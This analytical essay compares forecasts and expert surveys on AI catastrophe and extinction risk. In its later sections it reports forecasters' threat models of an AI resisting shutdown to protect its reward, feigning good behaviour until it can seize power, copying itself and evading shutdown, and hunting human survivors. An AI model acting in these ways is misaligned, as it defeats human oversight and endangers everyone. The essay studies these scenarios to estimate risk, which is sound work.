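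Dividing the direct answer by the implied chance of a 95% fall gives the r, or chance of extinction after such a fall, that would reconcile them. It is 0.3 ÷ 12.16, or 2.5%, on the community forecasts, and 0.3 ÷ 3.66, or 8%, on the track-record version. A forecaster who accepted the community figures would have to believe that 39 out of 40 such collapses leave survivors. That view is possible, but when asked, Metaculus users gave an r of 22% to 29%, about three to twelve times the r needed. The reply shows that the forecasts were logically compatible, but not that the people making them had a consistent picture of what would happen.

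The 2100 deadline doesn't explain much of the conflict either, because forecasters expect extinction by AI to happen well before then if it happens. In November 2025, forecasters on a question listed beside jzima's gave a median date of July 2046 for the death of the last human if an AI catastrophe caused extinction before 2300.

By late 2025 most of the conflict between the direct and conditional forecasts had disappeared. The direct question on extinction had risen to 1% in October, with about 1,800 forecasters, and the first step of the Ragnarök series stood at 33%. A single question can replace the later steps in the series. It covers whether a global catastrophe from any cause would reduce the population by 95% or more, and it stood at 10% alongside Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million, how many* (2020). Multiplying 33% by 10% gives a 3.3% chance of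 a 95% fall. To match the direct question's 1%, r would have to be 30%, but forecasters gave 22% that month. With r at 22%, the conditional questions imply a 0.7% chance of extinction, compared with 1% from the direct question.

This agreement depends partly on the 10% given by the 43 people who answered the shortcut question, which may be too low. In the autumn 2025 chain, 8% of catastrophes are caused by AI and become 95% falls (27% × 30%). The series' "other risks" category would add about 5 percentage points if its 20.6% share of catastrophes on Metaculus in late 2024 still applied. Nuclear war and pandemics would add more. Using 13% instead of 10% lowers the reconciling r to 23%, even closer to the forecasters' own figure.

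A smaller conflict remains between the October 2025 forecast on lbiii's question, which gave a 2% chance of AI reducing the population below 5,000, and the forecast for extinction from all causes, which was half that. These events differ by fewer than 5,000 survivors, so the difference between them explains the conflict much less well here. Both forecasts can be right only if survivors last until 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI reduces the population below 5,000.

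will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, raises a similar difficulty. The community forecast there was also 2%, so anyone who accepts it and is nearly sure of AGI by mid-century should give extinction before 2100 at least 2% as well. Rounding could explain part of the discrepancy, since 1.4% and 1.6% would appear as 1% and 2%. The crowds also differ. Only 142 people answered will_aldred's question, and Tamay warns that people who worry most about global catastrophes are more likely to forecast them and keep their forecasts up to date. The larger crowd may have its own downward bias, because nobody can collect a reward for having predicted extinction.

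### What conditional questions gain and lose

A conditional question makes forecasters think about what separates catastrophe from extinction. At the third step, they have to imagine that AI has already killed a tenth of humanity and consider what would happen to everyone else. They can also answer in ordinary percentages instead of tiny fractions of a percent.

Breaking a forecast into steps also shows where it changed. When the implied chance of a 95% fall from AI dropped from 7.5% to 2.2%, the change was in the third step. The rise in the direct forecast from 0.3% to 1% can't be traced this way, because forecasters could have become more worried about AI, about pandemics or about the survivors' prospects. McCaslin and colleagues used conditional questions to identify what would change people's views on AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions,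 then estimated how informative the answer to each would be about AI extinction by 2100.

The main drawback is that different people can answer each step. In autumn 2024 the second step had 368 forecasters on Metaculus, but the third had only 226. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is absurd can register that in the second step and has little reason to continue to the third. Those who do continue may find the whole scenario plausible, including its ending, which would raise the forecast for the third step. Multiplying the steps would then combine a sceptical group's view of whether a catastrophe will happen with a more worried group's view of how it would end. The tournament had less of this problem because nearly the same people answered both of its questions.

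Some steps also have very few forecasters. Only 30 people had answered a question, added to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021), about whether a catastrophe from an "other risk" would kill 95% of humanity. A single argument can shift the estimates of a group that small. Linch, a commenter quoted in the forum post on aggregate forecasts, thought one of their own comments had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%.

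Errors multiply along the chain too. If the probability for each of the three steps is 50% too high, the final probability is about 3.4 times what it should be. In August 2025, the middle half of forecasters' answers ran from 10% to 60% for the first step and from 13% to 54% for the second. A forecaster at the bottom of both ranges would give AI catastrophe a 1.3% chance, while one at the top of both would give it 32%.

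The chain also assumes that each catastrophe has one cause and that only one happens. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity in 2040 and an AI killed a third of the remainder in 2070, it isn't clear how a forecaster should have answered the second step. Tamay tested the effect of overlaps on an earlier set of forecasts. Adding up the causes as if only one could happen gave a 3.67% chance of a 95% fall in population, and treating them as independent gave 3.64%. AI alone contributed 2.6%, so overlaps could have inflated the total by at most about one percentage point. Mistakes in the individual forecasts could change the total by far more.

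However, only the third step and r affect q. An error in the first step changes the expected number of deaths from AI but not the split between extinction and lesser catastrophes. The fall in the third step from 68% to 22% is therefore a bigger problem for this comparison than the wide disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen.

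## Surveys and panels with other thresholds

The tournament and Metaculus each give one probability for AI catastrophe and another for extinction or near-extinction. Most other surveys ask about only one of these, and several use their own thresholds, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. These surveys help show how likely people think an AI disaster is, but only one, a 2008 poll, also gives a ratio between the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction.

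### The 2008 poll

In July 2008, people at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford filled in an informal survey about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers at three levels of severity. The last column is the probability of a billion deaths divided by the probability of extinction.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio |
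|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 33 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |

Taken literally, a ratio of 1 means an AI that killed a billion people would be certain to kill everyone else. That would make q 100%, compared with 18% for the tournament's superforecasters and 25% for its AI experts.

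The respondents probably didn't believe this. Suppose three people answered 5%, 5% and 10% for a billion deaths, and 1%, 5% and 5% for extinction. Both medians would be 5%, even though two of the three thought humanity might survive such a disaster. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so few would write 4% to show that they thought extinction slightly less likely than a billion deaths.

Blank answers could also have pushed the ratio towards 1. Sandberg and Bostrom left them out but warn that some may have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". If someone gave a billion deaths a 5% chance and left extinction blank because it seemed impossible, the first median would include their 5% but the second would omit their zero. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend taking the results "with a grain of salt" and mention several biases that may have affected them, including the availability heuristic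 (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind). They plot the individual answers but don't state how many people responded.

The poll's question also covers only superintelligent AI, unlike the tournament's. This excludes the more survivable disasters that people might cause with weaker systems, and so lowers the ratio. The poll's threshold of a billion deaths was about 15% of the world's population in 2008, somewhat higher than the tournament's 10%. But the poll counted all deaths up to 2100, while the tournament counted only those within five years.

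The Oxford poll's low ratio for AI partly reflects low ratios across the whole poll. The tournament's superforecasters had a ratio of 54 for nuclear war and 80 for engineered pathogens, while the Oxford respondents had 10 and 5. The Oxford ratio for AI was lower than the superforecasters' by a factor of 5.6, and the nuclear ratio by almost the same factor. The Oxford respondents seem to have thought that any very large disaster had a good chance of causing human extinction. The differences are less uniform in the comparison with the tournament's specialists, whose ratios were 4 for AI and 15 for nuclear war, against 1 and 10 in the Oxford poll.

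The order of the risks is more informative than the ratio of 1. Respondents to the 2008 poll ranked superintelligent AI seventh of the eight causes by likelihood of killing a million people, but joint first by likelihood of causing extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters also ranked AI higher for extinction than for catastrophe. Two different groups, 14 years apart, therefore thought AI disasters unusually likely to end in extinction. The 2008 poll supports that comparison with other threats, but it is too crude to show whether q is nearer 25% or 100%.

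### The LEAP panel's forecasts of catastrophe

The best recent figures for AI catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It ran from 19 May to 10 June and used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe. The institute's summary gives the experts' forecasts for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

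The panel also gave forecasts that didn't assume either scenario. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article about the survey, reports these for both groups. The table lists them alongside the tournament's medians.

| Median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, LEAP 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
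| AI experts, LEAP 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, LEAP 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters' probability for 2030 is ten times what it was in 2022, even though about half the time until 2030 had passed when they made the new forecast. Their probability for 2100 has hardly changed. They now seem to expect more of the century's danger to come early, which is consistent with the fact that both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress.

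The experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those from the tournament. These are different panels, so the gap doesn't show that AI experts became less worried as AI became more capable. The tournament's open call probably attracted specialists who were more worried, and LEAP's narrower wording, "directly caused by AI", may also have lowered the answers. The experts' median for 2100 is now about twice the superforecasters', down from 5.6 times in 2022.

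The assumed speed of progress affects the forecasts more than the choice of group does. Moving from slow to rapid progress raises the risk more than twelvefold for 2030 and roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which is correct only for the two later dates. According to Insider.gr, assuming rapid progress roughly doubled both groups' probabilities, which would put the superforecasters near 5% by 2100.

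These medians also allow a rough estimate of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Suppose one person held all of them and thought that the future had to match one of the two scenarios. If w is her chance of rapid progress, then for 2100:

5% = (w × 10%) + ((1 − w) × 2%)

This gives w as 37.5%. The same calculation gives 25% for the 2050 forecasts and 24% for the 2030 forecasts. These values are approximate because real progress could fall between the two scenarios, but based on them, the 5% forecast seems to reflect considerable doubt about whether AI will advance quickly. The 10% forecast is more relevant for someone who doesn't share that doubt.

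The institute's summary reports no forecast of extinction, so LEAP gives no value for q. Multiplying the panel's probabilities of catastrophe by the tournament's values of q would imply a 1.25% chance of AI extinction by 2100 for the experts (5% × 25%) and 0.43% for the superforecasters (2.4% × 18%). But this assumes that q hasn't changed since 2022 and is the same for both panels of experts. These assumptions are even harder to justify for the rapid scenario, because an AI that outperforms people at everything by 2030 could presumably hunt down survivors better than a capable assistant could. Rapid progress should therefore raise q as well as the chance of catastrophe.

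### The smaller harm event

LEAP also asked about a far lower threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

Any AI catastrophe would meet this threshold, since it would kill more than 16 million times the 50 people required. Dividing the probability of a harm event by that of a catastrophe gives 62 ÷ 2, or 31, for the experts and 70 ÷ 0.88, or about 80, for the superforecasters, although this isn't the ratio needed here. The experts' medians therefore imply that about 3% of the futures with a harm event by 2050 also include a catastrophe by then, and the superforecasters' medians imply just over 1%. A single future could contain dozens of harm events, so the chance that any particular one becomes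 a catastrophe would be lower.

Compared with the experts, the superforecasters thought the small event more likely and the catastrophe less than half as likely. They expect AI to hurt people, so their low forecasts of catastrophe reflect doubt that the harm would grow to hundreds of millions of deaths.

Forecasters also had partly different causes in mind for the harm event and the catastrophe, so a high probability for the first is weak evidence about the second. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they most often expected the harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. An error that blacked out a region for two weeks could cost $100 billion, and perhaps kill 50 people, without making extinction any more likely. For the catastrophe question, forecasters mentioned engineered pathogens,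 autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI escalated, and an uncontrolled AI that turned on humanity.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used a threshold of a million deaths. This is closer to the threshold for an AI catastrophe, but still about 820 times lower. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds.

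For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. These are far higher than the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave for AI catastrophe by 2030.

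Most of the difference comes from the meaning of "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. An expert who expected a plague with two million victims would therefore assign points to the same category as one who expected a very expensive wave of fraud. The results don't show how many of the points stood for deaths.

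The money threshold is also much easier to reach than the death threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks were already estimated to cause more damage than that each year. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of it. For five risks, the probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against them. These included environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment. Either could plausibly cost $100 billion, but AI-driven unemployment seems much less likely to kill a million people by 2030.

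Comparing the Delphi results with LEAP's harm event gives some idea of how much the intangible harms may matter. The harm event requires only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion. LEAP's forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031 if it happened by 2050, which implies a probability by 2031 of about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single risk, by an earlier date, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. The panel was much more worried, gave many of its points to harms such as authoritarian rule, added up losses over five years where LEAP asks about one event, or did some combination of these.

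Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say that the descriptions within a level may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Between 34 and 163 self-described specialists in each risk rated it. The published probabilities are means, which a few very high answers can raise.

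Even a version of the scale that counted only deaths would not give q, because its top level has no upper limit. A disaster that killed 1.1 million people and one that killed everybody would both count as "catastrophic". The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities includes the probability of extinction, which could make up nearly all of that figure or almost none.

The 24 probabilities can't be added together to get the chance that at least one risk turns out catastrophic, which respondents weren't asked for. Eighteen of them are 10% or more, so the sum would be at least 180%. The risks overlap, since an AI that helps to make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and if one risk turns out catastrophic, others probably will too. For someone whose estimates matched the survey means, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have to be at least 21.5%, the highest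 single figure, but it could be far higher.

### Samotsvety's million deaths

In 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety used a version of the same threshold that counts only deaths, not financial losses or lost freedoms. It asked seven of its forecasters how likely various causes were to directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The aggregate forecast for AI was 10%.

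Six forecasters answered the AI question, with 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One of the highest estimates seems to come from a calculation that a forecaster set out in the comments. This person gave a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it didn't:

(40% × 70%) + (60% × 20%) = 28% + 12% = 40%

Nearly a third of that total comes from futures without superintelligence, through wars fought with AI or through misuse. The calculation counts deaths in AI-powered wars as AI deaths, but a commenter elsewhere in the same list doubts that they belong there. Some of the spread from 1% to 40% may therefore come from forecasters answering different questions.

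Samotsvety deliberately let its categories overlap. If an AI invented a biological weapon and a state used it in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The overlap avoids a problem with the tournament's pathogen questions, where a forecaster might have counted such a plague only once. It also makes the AI figure broader than the 2008 poll's 10% for superintelligent AI. The poll covered 92 years and Samotsvety's question only ten, so the matching percentages reflect very different levels of concern.

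At this threshold, Samotsvety puts AI well below war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%). The 2008 poll also put AI below both at a million deaths. Samotsvety gives no figure for a billion deaths or for extinction, so its forecast can't be used to tell whether AI would overtake war and pandemics at higher death tolls, or to calculate a catastrophe-to-extinction ratio.

### Surveys about extinction or disempowerment

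Other surveys ask about the very worst outcomes but not about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The largest are the surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 1,321 researchers in the 2023 round answered the general version of the question about extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean of 14.4% cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* comes from another version of the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general version ranged from 0% to 70%.

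AI Impacts collected responses for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% in the previous round to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

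The doubling of the median makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%. If a few per cent of them had chosen 5% instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10%, quite possibly to 5%. When so many people choose either 5% or 10%, a small change in opinion can double or halve the median. The mean is a better guide here, and it suggests a modest rise in concern. The answers were well over a year old when they were published, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

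The 2024 round asked researchers how concerned they were about less extreme harms, but not how likely they thought those harms were. Portfolio reports that around 70% thought it a substantial or extreme concern that dangerous groups might obtain tools such as engineered viruses. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. These shares of concerned researchers can't substitute for the missing probability of catastrophe, since a person can be extremely concerned about something that has a 1% chance of happening.

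Other groups have answered similar questions with very different results:

- Fifty-nine AI safety leaders and thinkers, surveyed in February 2026 before a summit on existential security, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The published result names no cause, so it may include risks other than AI.
- The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper attributes the gap with AI researchers partly to self-selection and partly to changes in the wording.
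- Fifty Nordic researchers and experts answered a poll by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, while others thought the risk low or declined to estimate it.

Depending on who answers, the typical figure for much the same outcome can be 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. This spread is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how likely extinction is, but it might matter less for q. The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed far less about q by 2100 than about the chance of a catastrophe. The safety leaders and the AI researchers might agree just as closely about q, but these surveys don't show whether they do. An additional question about the chance that a tenth of humanity dies would have largely answered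 this.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models in November 2026. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Treating the models as a new panel of experts alongside the human surveys would probably count some of the same opinions twice.

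### Combining figures from different surveys

LEAP asks only about catastrophe and AI Impacts only about extinction or disempowerment, so calculating q from them means dividing one survey's figure by the other's. With the AI Impacts researchers' 10% and the LEAP experts' 5% by 2100, the result is an impossible 200%, perhaps because the researchers' question includes disempowerment and has no deadline.

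Even when the questions match, q can be misleading if the two probabilities come from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 the head of a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic publicly gave a probability of more than 10% that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. This is a forecast of extinction in the strict sense, and its deadline is earlier than 2050. Dividing it by the LEAP experts' 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 gives a q of more than 500%, which is impossible. The same error is harder to notice when the result is below 100%. For instance, dividing the 0.38% chance of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 by the LEAP experts' 5% gives a believable 7.6%, but this figure doesn't represent either group's opinion.

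The table lists the main figures, with a ratio only where the same source gives a probability for both a mass-death threshold and extinction.

| Source | Threshold | Date | Figure | Usable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Superintelligent AI kills 1 million; 1 billion; everyone | By 2100 | 10%; 5%; 5% | 1 (1 billion deaths to extinction) |
| LEAP experts, in Insider.gr | AI catastrophe | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% | None |
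| LEAP superforecasters, in Insider.gr | AI catastrophe | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.1%; 0.88%; 2.4% | None |
| LEAP, from the Forecasting Research Institute | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% (experts); 70% (superforecasters) | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | By 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | None |
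| Samotsvety | AI kills more than 1 million people in one year | Within ten years of 2024 | 10% (range 1–40%) | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round, in Kauk | Extinction or disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | None |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round, in Portfolio | Extinction or disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | None |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | By 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | None |

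## Why an AI catastrophe might or might not end in extinction

The few sources that give a value for q, the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction, don't show how forecasters arrived at it. The best evidence of their reasoning is what the forecasters wrote. Hadshar quotes the rationales of the tournament's teams, and in their 2023 follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues had the concerned and sceptical groups list the best arguments on both sides. Most of these arguments apply only to some routes to catastrophe, so which ones are relevant depends on whether a forecaster is picturing an AI that has escaped control, a terrorist with a pathogen or a war.

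### The case for a high q

One team's AI expert imagined a system trained to maximise a numerical reward. Tampering with the source of the reward would often be easier than earning it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down, so a system that foresaw this could protect its reward only by stopping them. The expert thought this would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

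The argument covers only loss of control, and even in that case it supports catastrophe better than extinction. Only governments, armies and engineers could switch off an AI. An AI that killed only to protect itself from them could stop once no survivor could threaten it. For extinction to follow, it would have to treat every survivor as a future threat, perhaps because their descendants might build a rival AI.

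A hostile AI could also keep acting after its first attack, whereas a pathogen stops spreading when it can't reach anyone else and a nuclear war ends when the missiles run out. One of the tournament's teams noted that a pathogen or a nuclear war could kill most people in cities, but that the remaining isolated groups would be increasingly hard to eradicate. An AI could search for those groups and try other ways to kill them, and some members of the team expected it to invent technologies nobody has thought of yet. This ability to keep attacking raises q for loss of control but has little effect on q for the other routes, except in the rare case where people use AI to try to kill everyone.

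Other forecasters described ways in which an AI could kill survivors without looking for them. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or turn all available matter into computing hardware. These changes would affect the whole planet, so they answer the objection that people in remote places would survive. They would also be the hardest for an AI to carry out. The atmosphere holds roughly a million billion tonnes of oxygen, and removing enough of it to suffocate people would take far more industry than exists today. For this to count in the tournament, an AI would have to build that industry and remove the oxygen by 2100. One team also asked why AI systems would confine themselves to Earth's resources when space has far more.

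Another argument is that disaster needs to happen only once. One team argued that a single careless developer could create the AI that causes it. The same applies to every route, since one terrorist or one false alarm could also be enough. But repeated chances raise the probability of catastrophe as well as the probability of extinction, so they raise q less than one might expect. Suppose the world faces ten independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one catastrophe in ten ends in extinction. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% and the chance of extinction is 1.0%, so q is still about 10%. It rises much only when catastrophe becomes nearly certain. With 50 dangers at 10% each, q is about 40%, because the chance of catastrophe is already close to 100% while the chance of extinction is still rising with each added danger.

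### The case for a low q

The most common argument that a catastrophe would stop short of extinction is that killing the last few people would take a lot of effort and gain an AI very little. One team estimated that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 people are uncontacted, both above the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Another team compared tribes in Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which humans have had no reason to exterminate.

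The concerned group in the 2023 study preferred a different comparison. When humans arrived on most continents, many of the large mammals there died out, even though this didn't require anyone to intend it. Both comparisons have some merit. Raccoons do well around people, but large animals that breed slowly often don't, and humans belong to the second group. The mammals are the better guide if an AI would compete with us for land and resources, and the raccoons are if it would mostly ignore us.

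Concerned participants knew the argument about remote populations well. When they summarised the sceptics' case, one wrote that killing everyone "probably requires that the AI actively wants to kill everyone", and another put the chance of doing it with current technology at about 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree about whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI.

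When nobody is directing the catastrophe, the difficulty of killing everyone hardly depends on how advanced the AI is. An AI error that wrecked the power grid and the food supply would kill people who rely on them, but uncontacted tribes don't. A war kills mainly the people who live near its targets. A pathogen could spread further, although one team thought humanity would survive even the worst bioweapon if a single tribe were fully isolated. That may be true, but if the only survivors were a tribe of a few hundred, it would still count as extinction under the tournament's definition.

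Forecasters also expected people to defend themselves. One team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, and imagined them attacking a hostile AI while it was still trying to gain control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories. Defence at that stage would prevent the catastrophe, so it lowers the probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction and need not change q. Defence lowers q only if people can still resist after a tenth of humanity has died. That seems more plausible against a pathogen, where survivors can isolate themselves and work on a vaccine, than against an AI that has already beaten the major armies.

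The broadest reason for a low q is that in many AI catastrophes, nobody would be trying to kill everyone. Terrorists, faulty control systems, generals with bad software and some AI systems that escape control can all cause enormous numbers of deaths without that aim. One team imagined a military computer virus that passes a test in which it must start a nuclear war against a hostile state, then starts a real one to demonstrate its ability. The virus escapes its makers' control, but its target is one country. Another team thought that AI systems would be more likely to want to control people than to destroy them, because people could be useful.

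### An average over routes

The arguments cover different routes to catastrophe, so q is an average of each route's chance of ending in extinction, weighted by the share of catastrophes that route causes. The table shows a hypothetical example.

| Hypothetical route | Share of AI catastrophes | Chance of ending in extinction | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 40% | 50% | 20% |
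| All other routes | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 21% |

The total is between the 18% and 25% that the tournament's medians imply, but other assumptions would produce it too. For example, q would also be 21% if loss of control caused only a fifth of catastrophes but nearly always ended in extinction. Someone who held the views in the table would also change her estimate from 21% to either 50% or 2% once she knew what had caused the catastrophe.

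Loss of control accounts for 94% of the extinctions in this example, so q depends mostly on how common and lethal that route is. Halving the chance that it ends in extinction, from 50% to 25%, lowers q to 11%. Doubling the chance for all the other routes, from 2% to 4%, adds only about one percentage point to q.

Even a single named risk can cover several routes to catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest probability of catastrophe of any risk in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, the study defines it to include harm from malicious people, from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals and from unintended failures.

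The 2023 study shows how differently people divide extinction among the routes. These are the two groups' median probabilities of extinction by 2100.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI, intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI, unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Misuse makes up about 3% of the concerned group's total and half of the sceptics'. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of 17 for misuse and by a factor of 600 for AI intentionally causing extinction, so they mostly disagree about AI systems that act on their own.

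They also seem to disagree about q, whereas the tournament's two groups had similar values for 2100. Dividing each group's probability of existential catastrophe by its probability that AI kills more than 60% of humanity gives 63% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 32) and 12% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 1). These aren't true values of q, because the death threshold is 60% rather than 10% and the study's existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. But both groups used the same definitions, so these are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. If the concerned group mainly pictured loss of control and the sceptics pictured a mixture of scenarios, that would explain some of it. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these participants because they disagreed, so forecasters in general are probably less divided.

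### Whether smaller disasters would prompt protection

AI may cause smaller disasters before it causes a catastrophe, and people may learn from them. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some forecasters expected these warnings to lead to protective mandates before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. There would probably be time for some warnings. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen by 2035, assuming it happens by 2050. But forecasters on both sides of the debate agreed that faster AI progress leaves society less time to adapt.

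If the forecasters who expect mandates are right, both catastrophe and extinction become less likely, but the effect on q depends on which kinds of catastrophe the mandates prevent. Of 100 possible futures that match the hypothetical table, each with one AI catastrophe, about 21 end in extinction. Rules that prevented half of the catastrophes from misuse, accidents and war would leave 70 catastrophes and almost as many extinctions as before. This would raise q from about 21% to 29% even though the rules were working, because most of the catastrophes they prevented were ones humanity would have survived. Rules that prevented half of the loss-of-control catastrophes would leave 80 catastrophes and 11 extinctions, so q would fall to 14%.

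The more survivable disasters are probably easier to prevent, because they tend to give more warning. A faulty control system can black out a city before another blacks out a continent, and governments can learn from a failed bioweapon attack what to prevent. But a capable AI that planned to seize power would have a strong reason to behave well until it was ready. One of the tournament's teams worried that people might not get many chances if the first attempt to make a powerful system safe went wrong.

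A catastrophe can warn survivors in time to prevent extinction. If an AI-designed plague killed a tenth of humanity and the survivors then banned the technology that made it possible, the ban might prevent a later extinction. This would lower q. But survivors would need enough time to act, and an AI that attacked everywhere at once would not give them that time.

McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about a scenario in which, by 2050, AI systems have killed more than a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel of experts believes that the global response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The forecasters gave this scenario a 6% chance. On average, they would multiply their probability of AI extinction by 23 if it happened.

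This average is fragile because much of it comes from one person's strong opinion. Someone who gives an event a 6% chance can't raise a forecast more than about 17-fold when it happens without contradicting themselves, so at least one of the seven must have thought the event considerably less likely than 6%. The question also combines the disaster with the failed response, so the answers don't show what the forecasters would think if a million people died and governments then acted effectively.

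Another of the study's questions concerns developers who have to shut down an expensive AI system because it has started hoarding resources, spreading copies of itself or seeking power in some other way. If that happened, superforecasters would multiply their probability of extinction by 2.4 on average, and concerned experts by 1.4. Both groups seem to treat a warning mainly as evidence of danger, even when somebody acts on it.

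Forecasters disagree about whether a warning should make people more or less worried. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and participants in the 2023 study considered how their forecasts would change if it or a similar group found by 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Some concerned participants would become more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, but others would be slightly reassured that testing had caught it. Six concerned participants did lower their forecasts during the study, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

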